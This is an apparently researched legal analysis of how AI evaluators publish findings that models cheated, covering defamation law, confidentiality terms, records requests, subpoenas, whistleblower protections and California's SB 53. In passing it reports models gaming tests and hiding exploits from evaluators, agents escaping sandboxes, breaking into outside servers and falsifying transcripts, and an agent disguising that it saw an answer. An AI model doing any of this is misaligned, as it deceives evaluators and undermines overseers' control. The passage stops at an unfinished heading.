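No developer appears to have sued METR, AISI or CAISI over a finding that its model cheated. In the United States, the most likely claims would be defamation, which protects the company's reputation, and product disparagement, which covers false statements about its goods. "GPT-5.6 Sol cheated" is literally a statement about a product, so to win a defamation claim, OpenAI would have to show that readers took it as an accusation against the company. Readers are less likely to take it that way if "cheating" is clearly defined. For disparagement, OpenAI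 would generally have to prove that the statement was false and caused financial loss.

A prominent developer would probably also count as a public figure. It would then need clear and convincing evidence of "actual malice", meaning that the evaluator knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth.

The leading case on product tests is *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984). *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, and ruled for Bose. The Supreme Court sided with the magazine because choosing an inaccurate description of an ambiguous event didn't prove actual malice. The Court didn't decide whether the actual malice standard governs every disparagement claim, since nobody had contested that it applied. An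 evaluator who calls a borderline run "cheating" in good faith is in a similar position to the magazine.

*Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union* (2003) is more worrying for evaluators. *Consumer Reports* had rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because it tipped up in a test of sudden turns. Suzuki had evidence that the testers changed the course after the car had passed the original one, and that some staff wanted it to fail. A divided federal appeals court held that a jury could find actual malice. The parties settled in 2004 without a payment or a retraction.

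AI evaluators do something similar when they adjust a task until a model cheats. This is legitimate research if they disclose it, as *BAITBENCH* did by reporting the runs with and without the bans. If an evaluator tried ten prompts and published only the worst result as the model's normal behaviour, the developer could contest the finding with the argument from *Suzuki*.

Disclosure also helps under *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013). The maker of a drug for premature babies sued over a journal article that found lower mortality with a rival drug, complaining that the analysis had left out important data. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that conclusions drawn from non-fraudulent data can't support a false advertising claim if the article describes the data and methods accurately and the subject is one of legitimate scientific disagreement. It applied the same reasoning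 to the claim of injurious falsehood, a form of disparagement. METR reported three time horizons and explained how it handled cheating runs in each, which fits this reasoning well. However, *ONY* wouldn't protect invented transcripts, and a court might give an evaluator's blog post less protection than the article, which was peer reviewed.

Even a weak lawsuit can be ruinous for a small nonprofit. Anti-SLAPP laws, named after "strategic lawsuits against public participation", are meant to end such cases early. In California, a defendant can ask the court to strike a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, and a defendant who succeeds normally recovers legal fees. The law does not cover some sales claims about a competitor's products, so a developer that advertises a rival's cheating rate has less protection than METR. Federal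 courts disagree about whether such state laws apply in federal court.

In England, a company suing for defamation must show serious financial loss, but the evaluator generally has to prove that the statement was true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion or publication in the public interest. A 2024 EU directive provides for early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims in cross-border cases. CAISI faces the least legal risk, because the US Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims against the government for libel and slander.

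### Licence terms that restrict testing

A developer may have more leverage through its terms of service. Software companies have long used "DeWitt clauses", which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. The clauses are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests embarrassed the database company Oracle. Amazon's and Google's cloud terms have included a milder version, which permits publication if the tester discloses enough for others to replicate the test and lets the provider test the tester's own products. The disclosure requirement could be awkward for an evaluator that keeps its tasks secret.

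Bans on publication aren't always enforceable. In 2003, a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that forbade reviews without its consent. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. It might protect a researcher who signed up for a model on a developer's standard terms. An organisation like METR would find it harder to rely on the Act, which refers to individuals and doesn't cover negotiated access agreements.

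The terms of AI services also commonly prohibit bypassing safeguards or using outputs to build competing models. Research on cheating can come close to breaking these terms, for instance when someone trains a detector on a model's transcripts. In practice, the danger is that the developer suspends the researcher's account, which it can do without a lawsuit. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith.

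Developers have much less control over models whose weights anyone can download, including many Chinese ones. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict testing or publishing the results. An evaluator can run such a model on its own machines and keep an exact copy, which prevents most disputes over which version was tested.

### What a fair right of reply would include

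The US research-misconduct rules give an accused researcher the draft report, access to the evidence and 30 days to comment. A developer should similarly get the transcripts behind each reported case, the full instructions and settings, and a fixed period to respond. A week or two would often be enough, and the evaluator should be able to publish sooner if the behaviour endangers others. If the tasks are secret, the developer's staff could inspect them under supervision.

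The developer should be able to correct facts and propose a rerun, but not to veto the conclusion or delay it indefinitely. The evaluator should publish the developer's reply with the finding and list any changes it made in response. If a contract let the developer remove information, readers also need to know whether the conclusions depended on that information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains this for Anthropic's redactions.

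Neither the developer nor the evaluator should settle the remaining disagreements alone. ARC Prize has several useful rules: staff with an interest in a developer take no part in decisions about its models, sponsors can't edit or delay results, and an independent academic panel reviews the testing policy, though not every individual result. When an evaluator publicly accuses a model of cheating, the model's developer should be able to ask two or three outside experts to read the disputed transcripts without knowing how the evaluator labelled them.

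Developers already have one formal way to contest a CAISI finding. Under the Information Quality Act, US agencies must let affected people request corrections to information they have published, and NIST has a procedure for this. A developer could use it to argue that CAISI had misclassified a run. Courts have mostly refused to enforce the Act, so if NIST rejected the request, the developer would probably have to make its case in public.

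## What may an evaluator publish, and who can stop it?

If the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement, the developer may be able to remove evidence from the report, block a conclusion or prevent publication.

Evaluators accept these terms in return for access. Anyone can test a released model as a customer, but only the developer can supply unreleased models, training records, raw chains of thought and reports of internal incidents. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or would help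 malicious actors. It therefore shows this unpublished material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff may use only public information when they comment on a developer. METR treats even confirming that it lacks access to something as a possible leak, because people could work out by elimination what it does have access to. METR's silence about a model therefore isn't evidence that the model behaved well, or that METR tested it.

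### Three sets of terms

METR worked under different terms in each of its three best-known assessments of 2026:

| | Frontier Risk Report pilot (May) | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (June) | Hugging Face investigation (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Companies had no right to approve the public report | OpenAI had to review and approve the post | The disclosed terms include no general veto |
| Non-public information | Each company could redact or anonymise its own | OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on it | OpenAI could redact any of it |
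| Scope | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | Mainly the model's capabilities | Seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI defined |
| Edits after the developer's comments | Minor edits for accuracy, and some added information | None to conclusions, takeaways or tone | Corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

OpenAI had the most formal power over the GPT-5.6 Sol post, but METR could freely publish any part that relied only on information that was public by then. An evaluator whose conclusion is blocked can therefore wait for the model's release and repeat the test as an ordinary customer. The repeat would probably show the same kind of cheating, but it would lack the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's reports of internal incidents, which METR used to conclude that the model concealed misbehaviour.

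The pilot gave METR the most control over its text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval. But until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave for any reason without the public being told. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed in the pilot. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and left, and a company with a bad private report would have had the strongest reason to leave.

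METR called the pilot's terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but a month later it again submitted a post to OpenAI for approval. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the three METR researchers expect different terms in future. An evaluator's terms evidently vary from job to job, so readers have to check them for each report.

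The main limit on the Hugging Face investigation was its scope. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the models had concealed anything or worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded questions that a court would want answered when deciding whether OpenAI had been careless: how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the intruders had got.

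OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice because they had pointed out gaps in the data. They substantially expanded and revised their report each time, so two days was clearly too short. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. A lawyer who wants to prove what an agent "knew" would need to check whether a passage is quoted or paraphrased.

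Almost everything about an internal incident is non-public, so a right to redact any non-public information could be nearly as strong as a veto. OpenAI does not seem to have used it that way, since the published report contains much that embarrasses the company.

### How to read a redaction statement

METR puts a short redaction statement at the top of such reports. In the pilot, METR stated that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful to readers because METR had seen the redacted material.

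Readers can't tell from the statement how much the companies removed. METR flagged only redactions it considered highly relevant, which it describes as a subjective judgement, and it acknowledges that interesting supporting details were removed without any notice in the text. The statement also doesn't cover information that a company never showed METR, or claims that METR chose not to make. METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim if it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

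The statement is limited to what was "important to our conclusions", and the pilot's main conclusions were about whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. A company could have removed the details of a cheating incident without making the statement false, if the incident made no difference to those conclusions. Anyone relying on such a report for evidence of cheating should ask the evaluator whether redactions affected that finding.

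In its November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures warn readers about the gaps, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

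The roles were reversed in an earlier arrangement, in which Anthropic wrote a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models and METR reviewed drafts with and without the redactions. METR judged the redactions justified on balance and found that the public version marked them accurately. This kind of review is a good check on a developer's secrecy only if the developer can't censor the reviewer.

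### Is the result independent?

In its defence, METR says developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without them spreading further, and that it is very reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental disclosures. It also sees value in trying out methods before anyone builds a formal oversight system around them. METR has not taken funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from them, including credit from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation.

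The critics' best evidence comes from METR itself. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. An anonymous reader commented under METR's summary of the pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

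Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of outside "auditing" is premature. Cotra's reasons are that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra also argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

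That argument applies less to cheating than to long-term risk, because a cheating finding can rest on a transcript and a written rule that any competent reader can compare. There is therefore little reason to keep such a finding secret. The charge that developers dictate METR's conclusions also fits poorly with what METR has published about OpenAI. The worry about omissions is harder to answer, because METR admits that its relationships influenced what it left out, and no outsider can check how much.

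### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator also depends on the developer's staff to explain the data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said that the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI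 has not published the specific violations.

The researchers gave their account in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and they deny leaking to the press:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.
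- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

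The accounts are at least partly compatible, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing what he understood to be his job, especially if the rule was new. Without the specific allegations, an outsider can't judge whether any of the three dismissals was justified, and the answer might differ for each. Either way, if employees don't know what they may tell METR, they will probably tell it less, whatever the access agreement permits.

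### What became of "employee-like" access?

The letter also urged OpenAI to give independent evaluators the ongoing, "employee-like" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September 2026 after a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company.

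Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, so its project is the most relevant to cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

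Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That rule would have prevented it from publishing most of what Wijk and colleagues found about the Hugging Face attack. Transluce did obtain some useful protections. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

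Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. In litigation, an opponent could use an attestation against OpenAI as the company's own statement.

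METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall and considers the four organisations credible, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

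Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, reached a similar conclusion in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx noted that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

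Fuller access wouldn't settle what evaluators may publish. An evaluator can learn nearly everything a company knows and still be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR's heavily redacted assessment came three weeks later, in November.

### Trade secrets and broken promises

If an evaluator published a finding in breach of its agreement, the developer could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for misuse of trade secrets. No developer appears to have brought such a case over a cheating finding.

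Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Training methods and unreleased models would often qualify. The behaviour of a public model is much harder to protect because any customer can observe it. Developers often hide raw chains of thought from customers, partly because competitors could train models on them. Thousands of pages of this reasoning could well be a trade secret, but one sentence in which an agent plans to read the hidden tests has little value to a competitor.

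A contract claim is usually easier, because an agreement can cover information that isn't a trade secret. Free speech is a weak defence for someone who promised to stay silent. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not shield newspapers from liability for breaking a promise to keep a source's identity confidential. A journalist who receives a leaked finding is in a stronger position. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal trial court refused to stop a website publisher who had signed no agreement with Ford from posting the company's internal documents, even though Ford had probably shown that some were trade secrets.

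European law is somewhat more favourable to disclosure. The EU's trade secrets directive has an exception for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and English law recognises a public interest defence to breach of confidence. A model's cheating may not count as misconduct by anyone. Either defence would be much stronger if the evaluator were revealing that a developer had advertised a score it knew was false.

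### Requests for CAISI's and AISI's files

CAISI and AISI are government bodies, so the public can request their records. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't generally cover METR's files, because METR is private, but it can cover copies that a federal agency has obtained.

The main obstacle at CAISI would be Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", including a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers at least commercial information that the owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's technical documents would usually qualify.

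CAISI's own transcripts are less clearly protected from disclosure, because CAISI creates them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010, in a case Bloomberg brought against the Federal Reserve, that the central bank's records of its own loans were not "obtained from" the borrowers. A requester could argue that test transcripts are likewise not obtained from the developer. The developer would reply that the outputs in them came from its confidential model. That argument is fairly strong for an unreleased model but weak for one already on sale. No court appears to have decided the question.

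Other exemptions cover classified information and many internal drafts. If CAISI has a formal cooperative research agreement with a developer, a separate statute may let CAISI withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years. A developer that learns of a planned release can also sue to prevent it. A request for the instructions and scores behind a published finding on a public model would therefore be more likely to succeed than a request for everything CAISI holds on a developer.

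In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because it is part of a government department. Information that a developer supplied in confidence is exempt if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. AISI's own transcripts would more likely fall under the exemptions for commercial interests, national security or unfinished research. Under those exemptions, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure, and the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner.

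### Can a subpoena reach an evaluator's files?

A confidentiality agreement binds the parties who sign it, but they can't use it to keep evidence from a court. Many agreements expressly permit disclosure that the law requires, often after notice to the other side. In a US federal lawsuit, a party can subpoena documents from someone outside the case under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A claimant might want the private reports that METR wrote for the companies, the passages OpenAI cut, or METR's transcripts.

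The evaluator or the developer could object to a subpoena. A judge may cancel or narrow one that demands trade secrets or confidential research. If the claimant has a substantial need for the material and can't reasonably get it elsewhere, the judge can order disclosure on conditions, such as limiting access to the lawyers and their experts and requiring reasonable payment to the evaluator.

Rule 45 also offers some protection to experts whom neither side has hired, if the information demanded from them comes from a study that no party requested and does not describe the specific events in dispute. This could help METR if a customer sued OpenAI over one faulty result and demanded METR's general research on cheating. It would hardly help in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI requested the investigation of that attack and the investigation describes the events in dispute.

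The closest precedent is probably *In re Cusumano* (1998). Two business school professors had interviewed people at the software company Netscape for a book and promised them confidentiality. Microsoft, then defending an antitrust case, subpoenaed their notes and recordings. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the subpoena. It reasoned that academics who gather information for publication deserve protection similar to journalists', and that Microsoft could question the Netscape employees directly. METR could make a similar argument, but a court might consider its work different from scholarship because it tests products under agreements with their makers.

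A claimant should usually ask the developer first. OpenAI has its own copy of METR's private report and the original data, and a party to a lawsuit has fewer grounds for refusing than an outsider does. Asking the developer matters more when the assessment is embedded, because a subpoena covers only what the recipient possesses or controls. OpenAI will provide the devices that Transluce's staff use on site, and if the transcripts never leave OpenAI's systems, the evaluator may have little to hand over.

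Government files have additional protection. US agencies set their own rules on when employees may testify or produce documents in private lawsuits, so a claimant seeking evidence from CAISI would usually have to ask the Commerce Department and challenge any refusal in federal court. An English court can order someone who is not a party to the case to disclose documents that are likely to help one side or harm the other, if disclosure is needed to decide the case fairly or save costs. The government could resist an order against AISI by claiming public interest immunity.

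### Who can blow the whistle?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects frontier developers' employees from retaliation for reporting certain concerns if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

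Cheating on a test will rarely come near that threshold. An employee is more likely to be protected for reporting that the developer violated the law's transparency rules, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

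SB 53 does not protect an OpenAI researcher who takes a concern only to METR, because METR is not among the law's permitted recipients. The law also protects only employees, so it would not stop a developer from ending an outside evaluator's access after the evaluator reported the developer to the attorney general. Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not invoke SB 53 in their letter.

Federal law gives evaluators a little more protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields any individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to impede reports of possible securities violations. A METR researcher who believed that a developer had knowingly used false test scores to raise money could therefore report the developer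 to the Commission, but could not publish the confidential evidence.

The EU's whistleblower directive extends to breaches of its AI Act. It protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and these could include an embedded evaluator. In Britain, a worker's agreement with an employer can't validly prevent a protected disclosure. A confidentiality agreement between an evaluator's organisation and a developer is a different contract, so the evaluator's staff would need legal advice before relying on that protection.

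## Does a finding trigger duties under US law?

No federal statute specifically requires a developer to report or publish a finding that its model cheated. The closest duties are in state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both deal with catastrophes, so most cheating findings trigger no duty on their own. A finding can still limit what a developer may say about its safety work, and in rare cases it could trigger a deadline for reporting to the state.

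The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well above that. Developers rarely publish how much computing a model took, so an outsider can't always tell whether the law covers a particular model, especially a small one like o4-mini.

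### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 serious casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and comes from a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

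The framework has to cover ten topics, including the use of outside evaluators and the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The law sets no standard for any of them. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

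A finding therefore triggers a duty under the framework only if the developer has promised to do something in response. If the framework commits the developer to repeat a capability assessment when new evidence makes it unreliable, the developer would probably have to do so after METR's report that cheating had spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the framework doesn't mention unreliable tests, the developer has no duty under it to act on the report.

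The kind of test the model cheated on also matters. Cheating on a hacking test usually makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, which at least leads to caution. But a model that games a safety test, or behaves well because it recognises the test, looks safer than it is, and the developer may leave out a safeguard that its framework requires.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could probably satisfy the last item by stating that METR tested the model, without reporting what METR found. If METR's work was one of the assessments being summarised, the developer would also have to summarise METR's results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reported METR's cheating finding, which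 may be more than the law requires.

This duty arises at release, so a finding published a month later doesn't oblige the developer to update anything. If the developer redacts part of the report, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, and the Attorney General could later compare that version with the redacted one.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Some of the incidents METR collected for its Frontier Risk Report could belong in such a summary. The public can't see these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

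A finding probably matters most under SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, it also covers statements about compliance with their frontier AI frameworks. A false claim about a coding score falls outside the ban, however badly the model cheated, though other laws may apply.

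The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that cites a safety test before anyone notices a problem can fairly rely on this exemption. Once an evaluator has shown the developer that the model gamed that test, repeating the claim without a caveat is much harder to call reasonable. No one appears to have used a cheating finding to make this argument yet.

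### The clause on models that deceive their developer

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm, and is the only one that a cheating finding is likely to meet. It has four elements, all of which must be present:

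1. The model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".
2. It does so to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring".
3. This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
4. The manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first element rules out most published findings. METR, AISI and CAISI don't require deception before they call something cheating, and when a model does deceive someone, it is usually the evaluator, not the developer. To make a finding useful under this clause, an evaluator should report any concealment separately and say whom the model misled.

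The third element is the evaluation exception. Researchers often build scenarios to provoke deception, and without the exception every successful provocation could become an incident to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test that comes close to the line. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then went further and built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had designed the test to elicit the escape, but arguably not the extra step. (The clause would matter only if Mythos had also deceived Anthropic.)

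The bill's history suggests that legislators deliberately left the fourth category without a harm requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited "certain categories" of incident to those that actually cause harm. In its analysis, the committee also cited models that hacked a chess opponent to avoid losing as an example of a rudimentary ability to evade human oversight. Legislators had therefore heard about cheating when they passed the clause, which excludes most of it.

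### Two easier cases

GPT-5 cheated on a benchmark when it downloaded walkthroughs of Cybench challenges. OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if it had run the test itself, because looking up an answer doesn't deceive anyone at OpenAI, get around its controls, or show an increase in catastrophic risk.

Whether a finding triggers a duty is less clear when the model concealed its cheating. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about hidden tests, but it was deceiving METR, not OpenAI. If it had done the same in one of OpenAI's own tests, the state would still have to show that an automatic scorer counts as "controls or monitoring". That argument looks weak, because a scorer measures performance and doesn't restrain the model or watch for dangerous conduct.

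The agent in the Frontier Risk Report that widened its margin of error to hide that it had seen the answer is a similar case. It misled people about a result but wasn't trying to escape supervision. A model that deleted log entries to hide its cheating would come closer to being reportable, but the developer would have to report it only if the same method could plausibly help the model do something far worse, such as disabling the system that detects break-ins. Repeated log tampering during ordinary work inside the company might qualify, though a single concealed cheat probably wouldn't.

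The exception can also make the same behaviour reportable in one setting and exempt in another. If a model deceived OpenAI's monitors during the scope test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could argue that the test was designed to elicit the deception. It could not argue this if the model did the same thing in an ordinary coding session. The distinction is defensible if reporting is meant to tell the state about surprises. But the more of these tests a developer builds, the more of the deception it observes will be exempt.

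### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

KQED reported in July that the finding triggered no duties under SB 53, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But KQED overlooked the law's fourth category of incident, which requires no harm, and read the exception too broadly.

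"This behavior" in the exception refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was running, measures capability, and nothing in its design called for deceiving OpenAI. KQED's own account supports this, since KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

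OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks, so the test was meant to elicit aggressive hacking, and a breakout was a natural extension of that. This argument is weaker because the clause is not about hacking. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a narrow exception. Because incident reports are confidential, a narrow exception places fairly little burden on developers.

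OpenAI has a better defence in the other elements. The clause seems to require that the deception itself demonstrate the increased risk. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, which circumvented the company's controls but was not clearly deceptive. Some agents also falsified their transcripts, which was plainly deceptive. But the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents were thinking about an automatic scorer, so this conduct was not clearly dangerous. California would have to argue that the escape and the falsification were parts of one course of conduct.

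Whether the attack met the risk threshold is hard to settle, because the law sets no number or baseline for "materially increased". The clause depends on risk, so it could apply even though there is no sign that the attack caused anything like $1 billion in damage. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes both cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The number of agents and OpenAI's slow detection also suggest increased risk. On the other hand, the attack was mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The law covers models used only internally, so the lack of a planned release doesn't excuse OpenAI, though it may affect how large the risk was.

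KQED's conclusion may therefore be correct, though the mismatch between the deception and the danger supports it more than the exception does. A cautious company would have reported the attack anyway, and OpenAI may have done so. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual incident reports from 1 January 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may not show whether OpenAI reported the attack.

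If the attack was reportable, the 15-day reporting period probably ran from 19 July, when OpenAI detected suspicious activity, to 3 August. It might have started later for the falsified transcripts, if OpenAI first learned about those from the outside investigators. In that case, an evaluator's finding would have been the "discovery" that triggered the duty to report.

An evaluator can also report an incident directly, because SB 53 requires a reporting channel for members of the public. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. An evaluator would have to check that its confidentiality agreement allowed the report.

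State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but thinks the work is unfinished. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of who and what counts as "frontier" by 1 January 2027. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

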